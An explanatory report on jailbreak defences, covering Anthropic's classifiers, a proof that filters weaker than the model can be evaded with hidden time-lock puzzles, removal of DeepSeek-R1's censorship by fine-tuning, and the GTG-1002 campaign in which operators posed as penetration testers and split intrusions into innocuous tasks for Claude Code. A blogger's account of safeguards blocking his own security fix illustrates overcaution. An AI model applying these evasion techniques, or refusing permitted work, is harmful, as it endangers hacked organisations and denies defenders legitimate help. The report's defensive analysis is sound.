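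The evidence on security is weaker. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk attacks, and the red-teamers found one. If the attempts were independent, a system no more secure than the original would do this well by chance about one time in nine. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. The final system is probably harder to break, but the numbers are too small to estimate by how much.

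Four of the 13 attacks on the original design got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. No attack on the final system did so in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. The bounty programme for the two-stage design without a probe also produced no such attack, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that design, using considerable effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty programme finds such an attack therefore depends on who takes part as well as on the system.

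The disguises also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two such attacks, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one and 49% under the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive a worse answer and be unable to tell. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

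### How many harmless requests are blocked

Even a false-positive rate well below 1% matters when harmful requests are very rare. Suppose ten of every million requests are harmful and a classifier catches 90% of them, or nine. The table applies three refusal rates from the tests to the other 999,990 requests. It treats every refusal as a false positive, which is nearly true when harmful requests are this rare.

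| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Blocked for each harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (prototype) | about 440,000 | about 48,900 |
| 0.38% (second version) | about 3,800 | about 422 |
| 0.05% (final system) | about 500 | about 56 |

In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the classifier blocks *f*(1 − *b*)/(*cb*) harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. Improving the catch rate barely changes this number. A classifier that caught all ten harmful requests at the 0.38% rate would still block 380 harmless requests for each harmful one. Lowering the false-positive rate reduces the number proportionally, which helps explain why Anthropic's researchers worked so hard to reduce refusals of harmless requests.

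The figure of ten in a million is only an illustration. If harmful requests were ten times as common, the numbers in the last column would be about a tenth as large.

The final rate is low for a typical user. Someone who sent 20 requests a day would get about four wrongful refusals a year at 0.05%, and 28 at 0.38%. But the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists probably get much more than their share of wrongful refusals.

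Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%, but the two figures come from different measurements. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the original design on live traffic, it refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. In 2026, however, Anthropic accepted many more false positives when it widened the safety margin for Claude Fable 5.

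### The UK institute's record

Most of these results come from Anthropic, which has an interest in them. The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests models from several leading companies. Its staff pose as attackers and report what they find to the developer. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and covering models released up to that October, states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The forbidden answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

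Jailbreaking leading models now takes longer. The institute tested two, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. For the earlier model, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. The later model required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours of work, roughly 40 times as much effort. The institute attributes the increase to extra layers of protection and names Constitutional Classifiers as an example.

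The seven-hour figure is hard to compare with the 27 hours that successful participants reported against Anthropic's original design. The institute's staff do this work full time and may have had more information about the systems, and the models were not necessarily the same. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

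The progress is also uneven. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. A company can report strong defences on the day it releases a model while users post screenshots of offensive output from it, because the company has heavily defended one narrow subject and the users are asking about something else.

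The institute has found little sign that models resist attacks better as they become more capable, which some researchers had expected because a cleverer model would see through tricks. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, people attacked a range of models, and the organisers compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability, and Davies notes that the more capable models did slightly better. But that difference is far smaller than a 40-fold rise in attack time, and he attributes the large gains to the money and effort that companies put into particular defences.

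Greater capability can even help the attacker. If a model can interpret a language or code that its classifier cannot, an attacker can use it to exchange messages with the model undetected.

### Whether a weaker filter must have holes

The 2023 paper *Jailbroken* warned against filters less sophisticated than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues, including the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, turned a version of this warning into a theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025).

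Their argument uses time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle hides a message so that anyone can recover it, but only after a set amount of computation. The best-known kind relies on repeated squaring. The solver starts with a number *r*, squares it *t* times in a row, and keeps only the remainder after division by *n*, which gives

r^(2^t) mod n.

The number *n* is the product of two primes, *p* and *q*. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, a solver squares ten times to get 16. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so the remainders of powers of 2 repeat whenever the exponent grows by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The exponent is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, *n* is so large that nobody can factor it in a reasonable time. Adding more computers doesn't help, because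 each squaring needs the result of the one before.

Suppose a filter checks requests before they reach a model. To keep computing costs low, the filter must run much faster than the model. An attacker can then hide a forbidden request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The filter cannot distinguish the hidden request from random digits.

The filter could reject anything that looks like random digits, so the proof needs one more step. A program that generates harmless requests makes many random choices, and Ball and colleagues show how to replace those choices with the locked message. The result reads like an ordinary request, and no fast filter can distinguish it from one. A filter that blocked such requests would also block harmless ones. The model in the proof, however, recovers the message, solves the puzzle and complies.

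The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The filter has significantly less computing time than the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it, and a large quantum computer would break the repeated-squaring kind. Newer constructions may resist one.
- The filter cannot see the model's internal workings when it is in use.
- The model behaves as the proof requires. The theorem says that there are models no fast filter can protect, which is weaker than saying that no model can be protected.

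The last assumption is the easiest to challenge, since no company would build a chatbot that searches ordinary sentences for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but argue that flaws which looked artificial in theory have often appeared later in practice. They cite a theft of more than $60 million in 2016 from programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports more direct evidence. A separate team, led by Jaiden Fairoze of Berkeley, applied the theorem's idea without the advanced cryptography. The researchers disguised forbidden requests so that the models could decode them but the filters could not, and got forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. This shows that the filters in some commercial systems are less powerful than the models they protect.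 The article's title overstates the proof, which does not cover every possible defence.

The theorem above is about filters on requests, so it only partly covers Constitutional Classifiers, which also check answers. Ball and colleagues have a second theorem for filters on answers. It holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model, but only where the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that quietly shuts out certain customers. The second theorem does not apply if a filter can easily recognise an answer as harmful, as it often can with plain instructions for making a nerve agent. The obfuscation attacks on Anthropic's first design show how an attacker can try to make an answer harder to recognise as harmful.

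The linear probe is a further exception, because it reads the model's activations and the proof assumes a filter that cannot. If a model has to decode a hidden request before answering it, the activations might contain some trace of the decoded request. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety measures have to involve the model's internals, and the probe is a small step in that direction. However, no proof shows that a probe would catch every such request, and the probe, like the filter in the proof, is far simpler than the model it monitors.

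NIST, the US standards agency, has published a related proof, based on the logician Kurt Gödel's reasoning, that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every attacker who adapts to it. The agency recommends that developers keep monitoring and updating their defences.

Neither result limits how difficult a developer can make an attack. A developer may deter most attackers, even though some jailbreak always exists, by making each one take days to find, watching for accounts that are searching for one, and retraining its classifiers when it discovers one. The UK AI Security Institute sees the benefit mainly as delay. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability will eventually be available in models with weak safeguards or none. Strong defences on the leading models give governments and laboratories some time to prepare before that happens.

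## DeepSeek-R1 and the removal of Chinese political censorship

In China, the state decides much of what a chatbot must refuse. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". The measures forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the rules as an extension of existing internet censorship, in which the government makes companies police their own platforms and punishes those that fail.

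Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator counted 238 services that completed the process in 2024. It can fine or close a company that breaks the rules, and its audits have focused on how models answer politically sensitive questions.

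### How a service passes the test

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, quantifies these duties. It lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern socialist values, and these include terrorism and pornography as well as subversion and separatism. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical information. The provider builds three banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month.

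| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample checked by hand | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions likely to draw out risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

With the smallest allowed samples, a model must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by blocking everything about China. Its model has to discuss politics in an acceptable way, which may be why Chinese models often recite the official position instead of refusing.

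The 90% mark applies to the model's unfiltered output, so deleting bad answers afterwards does not improve the score. This gives the company a reason to build the restriction into the model. It still needs filters because the standard also requires it to screen what users type, and it must set rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, nine months after the release of DeepSeek-R1. It grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. DeepSeek, Huawei's cloud business and Zhejiang University helped draft the 2025 version. The American research centre that translated it into English doubts that the stricter parts can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

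It is harder to establish whether such rules change what models say. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, a DeepSeek model refused about 36% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o never refused. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the key facts of a correct answer. One of the Chinese models described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

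Differences in training text could explain some of the gap between Chinese and foreign models, since decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese internet. If that were the main cause, a model should refuse far more questions in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found that the language of the question mattered much less than the model's country of origin. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, a Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused only 10% of the questions, compared with 32% to 60% for the three later Chinese models. But ChatGLM came from a university, which might also explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu do not claim to prove that regulation is the cause.

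### What the service deletes and what the model avoids

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before answering, in January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a much lower cost. DeepSeek runs R1 as a hosted service and also publishes the weights, so researchers can compare the hosted service with the model run from its weights.

In the official app, filters on DeepSeek's servers check both questions and answers. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the filters interrupt or overwrite responses on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the status of Taiwan. Downloaded copies of the model run without these filters.

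*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) tested the hosted version of R1 through DeepSeek's programming interface in February and March 2025, asking it in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. Four requests produced an error message about risky content and eight an empty reply. For another 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning used the topic's key terms but the answer contained none of them. None of this happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

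The error messages almost certainly came from a filter outside the model. The other cases are less clear, because only DeepSeek can see what happens between the model and the user. Counting key terms is also a rough measure of censorship, because it misses answers that name the topic and then repeat the government's position, and it can wrongly count answers as censored when they discuss the topic in different words.

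Tests on the downloadable model remove the first of these uncertainties. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected questions about sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They discarded any that three American models flagged as harmful, then kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97.3% of them and refused outright to answer the rest, skipping its usual reasoning in both cases.

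The researchers had kept only questions that R1 censored, so they wrote 30 new ones for each of 96 sensitive categories to measure how often it censors. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86. The rate was lowest for the Great Leap Forward, at about 67%. The categories come from material the Chinese government had suppressed, so the figures are weak evidence of how often R1 censors ordinary questions about China.

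The original 10,030 questions are more useful for comparing languages and models.

| Model and language | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|
| R1, English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, English | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1, English | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B, English | 0.13% |

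DeepSeek developed R1 from DeepSeek-V3, its general-purpose model. V3's much lower rate suggests that most of the censorship was introduced during R1's later training. The drop in Korean and Farsi suggests that this training covered some languages better than others, as ordinary safety training does.

QwQ-32B almost never censored these questions when the researchers ran it themselves, but was much stricter on Alibaba's website. Alibaba therefore seems to have applied most of its censorship through its online service, while DeepSeek built much of its own into the model's weights. Even R1 mainly censors answers to direct questions, and Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects.

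The result for the smaller models is less certain. DeepSeek made them by distillation, training existing open models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined the largest, with 70 billion parameters, and found refusals across a range of subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Naseh and colleagues had found censorship on only 0.15% of their questions. The two teams used different questions, and Rager and colleagues were searching for forbidden topics rather than measuring how often the model refused. A model can have a low average refusal rate and still be strongly restricted on some subjects.

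### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer the censored questions and named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The company identified about 300 censored subjects and built a system to detect censored answers in several languages. It then collected 40,000 user prompts that had produced such answers, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

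Each prompt needed a factual answer and a chain of reasoning. Perplexity said these were among the hardest parts to obtain but did not say where it got them, so outsiders cannot check the retraining data for errors or a political slant of its own.

Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, with people and AI systems judging whether it evaded the question or gave a sanitised answer. The company's model card, *R1 1776*, reports that the model matched the original in mathematics and reasoning. This suggests that removing the censorship did not reduce general ability, though Perplexity ran those tests on its own product.

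Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 questions to R1 1776 and found no censored answers. For 600 of the questions, they also asked two AI judges whether R1 1776's answers or uncensored answers obtained from the original R1 were more factual. One judge preferred the original R1's answers in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests.

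A 58% preference over 600 comparisons is too large to attribute to chance, but AI judges can share a systematic bias. The researchers were also comparing Perplexity's model with their own method of bypassing the censorship. The result is still plausible, because training a model to answer every question about a subject does not ensure that it knows the answers. A confident false account may mislead a reader more than a refusal would.

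Rager and colleagues found a second problem when they tested the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. To save memory, companies often round a model's parameters to fewer digits, a process called quantisation. The copy rounded to 8 bits refused questions on ten groups of China-related topics that the full-precision model did not refuse.

A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision model but was serving customers the rounded one. As a result, customers had been getting censored answers from a model sold as uncensored. Retraining may have changed the parameters so slightly that rounding undid some of the change. Perplexity had fixed the fault by 8 April 2025.

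### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to tighten its restrictions. Huawei trained it on 1,000 of its own Ascend chips. The company said the model resisted almost 100% of plain requests for harmful content, which by its definition included politically sensitive material, toxic speech and incitement to crime.

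The success rate fell to about 40% when users disguised the request, for example with role-play or coded text. ChatGPT had shown the same weakness to role-play in 2022.

Huawei reported an overall security score of 83% for the model, 8 to 15% above the original R1 and a large model from Alibaba, with a loss of less than 1% in general performance. These are the developer's own figures, and the security score combines political censorship with protection against harm, so it does not show how well the model handles either one.

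### Why refusals are easy to remove

Perplexity used ordinary fine-tuning, which can remove refusals that protect the public as well as those that protect a government. Which refusals disappear depends on the training data. Perplexity had collected examples about censored Chinese subjects and had no reason to train away other refusals, so R1 1776 kept many of its other restrictions. Rager and colleagues found refusals on weapons, fraud and self-harm even in the 8-bit copy, though someone with a different dataset could train those away too.

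Refusals are vulnerable because safety training leaves the model's knowledge in place and only teaches it when to withhold that knowledge. Removing a refusal therefore doesn't require teaching the model anything new about the subject, only weakening a recently learned behaviour. Qi and colleagues found that in Llama 2 this behaviour lies mostly in the first few words of a reply.

Naseh and colleagues also measured how little data it takes to teach a model to refuse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). When they added only ten examples, each ending in the same refusal sentence, the rate was 98.5%.

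Scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, but the censorship spread to other Chinese subjects that the added examples had not mentioned. If a few dozen examples can add a political refusal with little effect on the rest of the model, it is unsurprising that a modest amount of training can remove one.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* warns against taking this picture too far. It describes R1's censorship as a set of learned responses that retraining can replace with another set. The censorship is therefore not permanent, but removing it does not reveal a neutral model, because the training data already carries political assumptions. The refusals that returned in the 8-bit copy of R1 1776 support that caution, since a refusal can be easy to suppress and still leave traces that come back when someone alters the model again.

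A developer cannot prevent any of this once it has published the weights. It can publish a corrected version, but people who have already downloaded the model do not have to install it, and those who want the forbidden answers have good reason not to.

At one count, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had recorded 57,030 downloads of R1 1776 in a month and listed 11 further fine-tuned versions and 12 quantised ones. Deleting the original page would not remove these copies from other people's computers.

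### Restrictions meant to survive retraining

Some researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo. One method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and rewards the model for continuing to refuse after each one. Another, SEAM, ties harmful and harmless abilities together, so that an attacker who trains the model to give harmful answers also damages its general ability. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested both methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They found that simple, known attacks that need no fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

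Both defences leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and try to restrict access to it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues instead used their filter for biological threats to keep such knowledge out of the training data. To measure the effect, they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered and some on unfiltered data.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of such text. The researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences, which developers add after the main training run, and found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

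To overcome ordinary safety training, an attacker only has to get the model to use knowledge it already has. If that knowledge was filtered out of the training data, the attacker has to supply it, which takes more data, more computing time and some understanding of the subject. An attacker with enough of all three could still succeed.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous text supplied in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with other safeguards. It suits specialised knowledge better than common abilities. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, but could not remove everything that helps someone write a threatening letter and still have a useful language model. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than R1's 671 billion, and a more capable model might work out some of what the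 filter had removed.

Political censors can use the same technique. China's 2025 standard already calls for providers to filter all training data for illegal and "unhealthy" content and to reject any source in which such content makes up more than 5%. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items, 96% must be clean.

R1 had evidently learned about the Tiananmen protests despite any filtering of its training data, since researchers could get it to describe them, and Perplexity's retraining drew on that knowledge. If a future model had never read about the protests, retraining would have to teach it the history, and the model might invent details to fill the gaps. Filtering training data, the best available protection against the removal of safety measures, would therefore also make political censorship harder to reverse.

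### The case for releasing weights

Defenders of open release start with practical benefits. Kuo and colleagues note that users can adapt an open model to their own needs, run it privately on their own machines, and study it. A hospital or law firm can use one without sending confidential documents to the developer. A user outside China who runs R1 on their own machine can avoid both sending questions to DeepSeek's servers and having the app filter the answers. R1's low price also gave many people access to abilities that had been available mainly from a few expensive services.

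Their argument from transparency is stronger in this case. Because researchers had R1's weights, they could show that part of the censorship was in them. Rager and colleagues could likewise find the fault in R1 1776 because they could run the full-precision and rounded copies side by side. *Six misconceptions about large language models* notes that with a closed model, outsiders cannot distinguish what the model has learned to avoid from what a filter removes.

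Open weights also let people reject a restriction they consider illegitimate. If R1 had been closed, users would have received only the answers that DeepSeek and the Chinese government permitted. Governments elsewhere also pressure developers, as the dispute over Gemini's image generator illustrates, so defenders of open weights can argue that no single company or state should control what every copy of a model may discuss.

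However, openness does not guarantee that anyone will remove the censorship. Qiu and colleagues warn that companies may build products on R1 without realising that they have inherited its censorship. Retraining a model of R1's size costs more than most users or university laboratories can afford, so they depend on a company such as Perplexity to do it, and on its judgement about what counts as a factual answer.

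The harder objection is that the same freedom that let Perplexity remove political censorship lets others remove refusals about weapons, and a developer cannot allow one without the other. The danger depends on what the model can do. If it adds little to what a library or search engine already offers, removing its refusals does limited harm, and the benefits of openness may well outweigh it. The balance changes if the model can substantially help a novice with a weapon or a cyberattack, because the developer cannot reverse the release after finding out. It also matters whether other open models already offer the same help, a question that came up again in 2026 with Claude Fable 5.

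## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so anyone misusing the model has to do so through an account that the company can watch and close. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity, which it attributed to a group working for the Chinese state. The group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and disclosed the campaign on 13 November in a summary and a full report, both titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

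Claude Code is an agent, which means the model runs commands and other software in a loop, using the results to choose its next step. It can therefore do some of the hacking itself, whereas a chatbot can only advise a hacker. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work and ran safety classifiers to detect it. The restriction had support well beyond the company, since breaking into computers without permission is a crime in most countries.

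### The campaign

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat, a technology news site, put the number at four.

Human operators chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. Anthropic estimates that the model then did 80 to 90% of the practical work. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from studying a system to breaking into it, or to decide which data to take. In one of the report's examples, the model worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

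Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as secret, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Even so, the campaign was more autonomous than a case the company had reported that summer, in which people directed the model throughout.

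The sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its report gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group went unnoticed.

### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. Almost all the evidence comes from the company. Its report does not name any victims or include technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own records. It also does not explain why Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

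*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* describes objections from several independent researchers. The analyst Jeremy Kirk, speaking to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, agreed that AI would let attackers work on a larger scale. But he pointed out that the group had relied on standard, freely available hacking tools, and he wanted to hear from one of the 30 targets. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, tried to reproduce the attack and concluded that the findings were no reason to panic. Anthropic did not respond to Information Age before publication.

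The group's use of ordinary tools is weak evidence against Anthropic's main claim, which is about how much of the work Claude did with them. Anthropic itself reported that the group's development effort went into connecting existing tools to Claude.

The figure of 80 to 90% is more open to question. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and it can see only what happens inside Claude. A rate of several requests per second is good evidence that software was sending them, but it is little help in judging how much skilled planning people did elsewhere. Anthropic's summary also mistakenly gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

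Anthropic has mixed incentives in reporting the campaign. Admitting that spies used its product is embarrassing, but the story also advertises how capable the product is, and the report recommends AI for defence.

The US Congress took up the case within weeks. Logan Graham, head of the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified on 17 December 2025 at a hearing published as *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said that the hackers had not compromised Claude's internal code or Anthropic's systems, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. If the company's account is right, the group used Claude much as a paying customer would.

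### Why each request looked harmless

In one of two deceptions, the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing a client's defences. The claim was plausible because such firms do attack their clients' systems with permission, a practice called penetration testing. Claude could not check whether it was true. The operators played a false role themselves, rather than giving one to the model as DAN prompts had done with ChatGPT.

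They also split each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, none of which had the whole plan. Each task looked legitimate on its own.

A family that allows a boy one biscuit before dinner can run into the same problem. He asks his mother, his father and two grandparents in turn, telling each that he has not had any yet. All four say yes, and each applies the rule correctly given what they know, but the boy eats four biscuits. Teaching his grandfather to judge requests more carefully would not help, because the fourth request is worded exactly like the first. His grandfather can either refuse every request, which is unfair on days when the boy has had none, or ask the others what they have already given him.

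A check that considers only the current request involves the same tradeoff between helping a spy and blocking an honest tester. Better classifiers, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, do not remove this tradeoff, because even a perfect classifier cannot detect harm that does not appear in the exchange.

### From requests to accounts

The developer can look at an account's other requests, because even weak evidence adds up when it all comes from one account. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an intruder, and that an intruder is twice as likely as any other customer to make a certain kind of request. After one such request, the odds that the account belongs to an intruder are only about 1 to 5,000, so banning it would almost certainly be a mistake. If the account makes 15 different requests of this kind, and each counts as independent evidence, the odds double 15 times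 and reach about 3 to 1 in favour of an intruder.

These numbers are invented, and real requests are not independent, but the example shows why sustained activity exposed GTG-1002. The weakness of the method is that the evidence becomes convincing only after the intruder has received a good deal of help. A developer that acts sooner will close more accounts belonging to innocent users.

An intruder can also spread the work over many accounts. Anthropic responded to the campaign by expanding its detection systems and improving its classifiers for cyberattacks. It also began developing prototypes to catch autonomous attacks early and new techniques for investigating operations spread across many sources. It has not published figures showing how well any of these measures work.

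Because no company can see what a group does with a competitor's model, Anthropic shared information with industry partners and the authorities and has continued to publish reports on misuse. Malpedia's catalogue entry on the campaign lists 37 group labels beside an Anthropic report from September 2026.

Monitoring an account still leaves the problem of telling a real penetration tester from a spy. Both carry out many of the same steps, often in the same order. The tester has the system owner's permission, but nothing in the requests can prove it.

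### Verified access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer verified access for security work, which requires users who claim to work for a security firm to prove it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company replaced it with three: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, in May 2026 and added two tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

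| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| What individuals must provide | Government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and a description of their security work | Identity verification with government ID, proof of being 18 or over, and a physical security key for signing in |
| What organisations must provide | Registration details, a description of their work and a statement of their security measures; for Red Team, also evidence of expertise | An application form and a business identity check, followed by OpenAI's own review; Red needs separate approval |
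| What the entry tier unlocks | Defensive work, such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real | Fewer refusals for similar defensive work, but mostly not on the newest models |
| What the higher tiers unlock | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems (up to 75 users), or on critical infrastructure such as power grids (up to 25) | Authorised attack testing, fewer refusals on the newest models, and models specialised for security |
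| Target waiting time | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team (currently longer), none set for Specialized | None published |
| Privacy | Anthropic retains data, and its staff can review flagged requests; some organisations have an exemption from retention | Approval does not include an exemption from data retention, which organisations must arrange separately |

Individuals can apply only for the entry tier in either programme. Neither company lifts every restriction, even in the top tier. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, among other things, and OpenAI limits users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

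Anthropic requires a small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar credential, for example, to have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference, test report or contract document. GTG-1002 would have had to pass those checks under its cover story, though a state could set up a real company and wait a year. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government. OpenAI describes its criteria more loosely, as a mix of identity, risk, intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

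Someone who stole an approved account would get the looser restrictions without passing any of these checks, so both programmes also set rules for account security. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to register a physical key, and Anthropic will tighten its sign-in rules for Defense Access on 15 December.

Approval can be quick. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who was blocked by Claude's safeguards one morning and approved by Anthropic about three hours later, under the earlier single-tier programme. But OpenAI admits that a technical error in its verification process removed some users from Daybreak Blue, and it told them to apply again. One of them writes in a post on the company's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, that he had held approved access for more than a month, reapplied and was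 then judged ineligible. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn such a decision or explain the checks behind it, and the programme is not available in every region.

The loss of privacy may matter more to many security teams than the paperwork. Their requests can include unpublished flaws in their own products, so a stored copy would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, excluded organisations whose contracts prevented the company from keeping their data. Anthropic now accepts such organisations if they have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models and use the programme only for internal work. It also plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control.

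### The complaint from honest defenders

The engineer who writes the blog ./techtipsy ran into these restrictions while working on his own product. He had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements, and it found a flaw with a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), he objects to waiting days for permission, handing over a passport and giving up control of his data with no guarantee of approval. He writes that criminals simply use models without safeguards. He eventually turned to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it.

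OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but argues that they reduce the risk enough for it to offer powerful tools to more defenders than it otherwise could. Anthropic argues that defenders need the same abilities that attackers exploit, and says its own investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from the GTG-1002 campaign.

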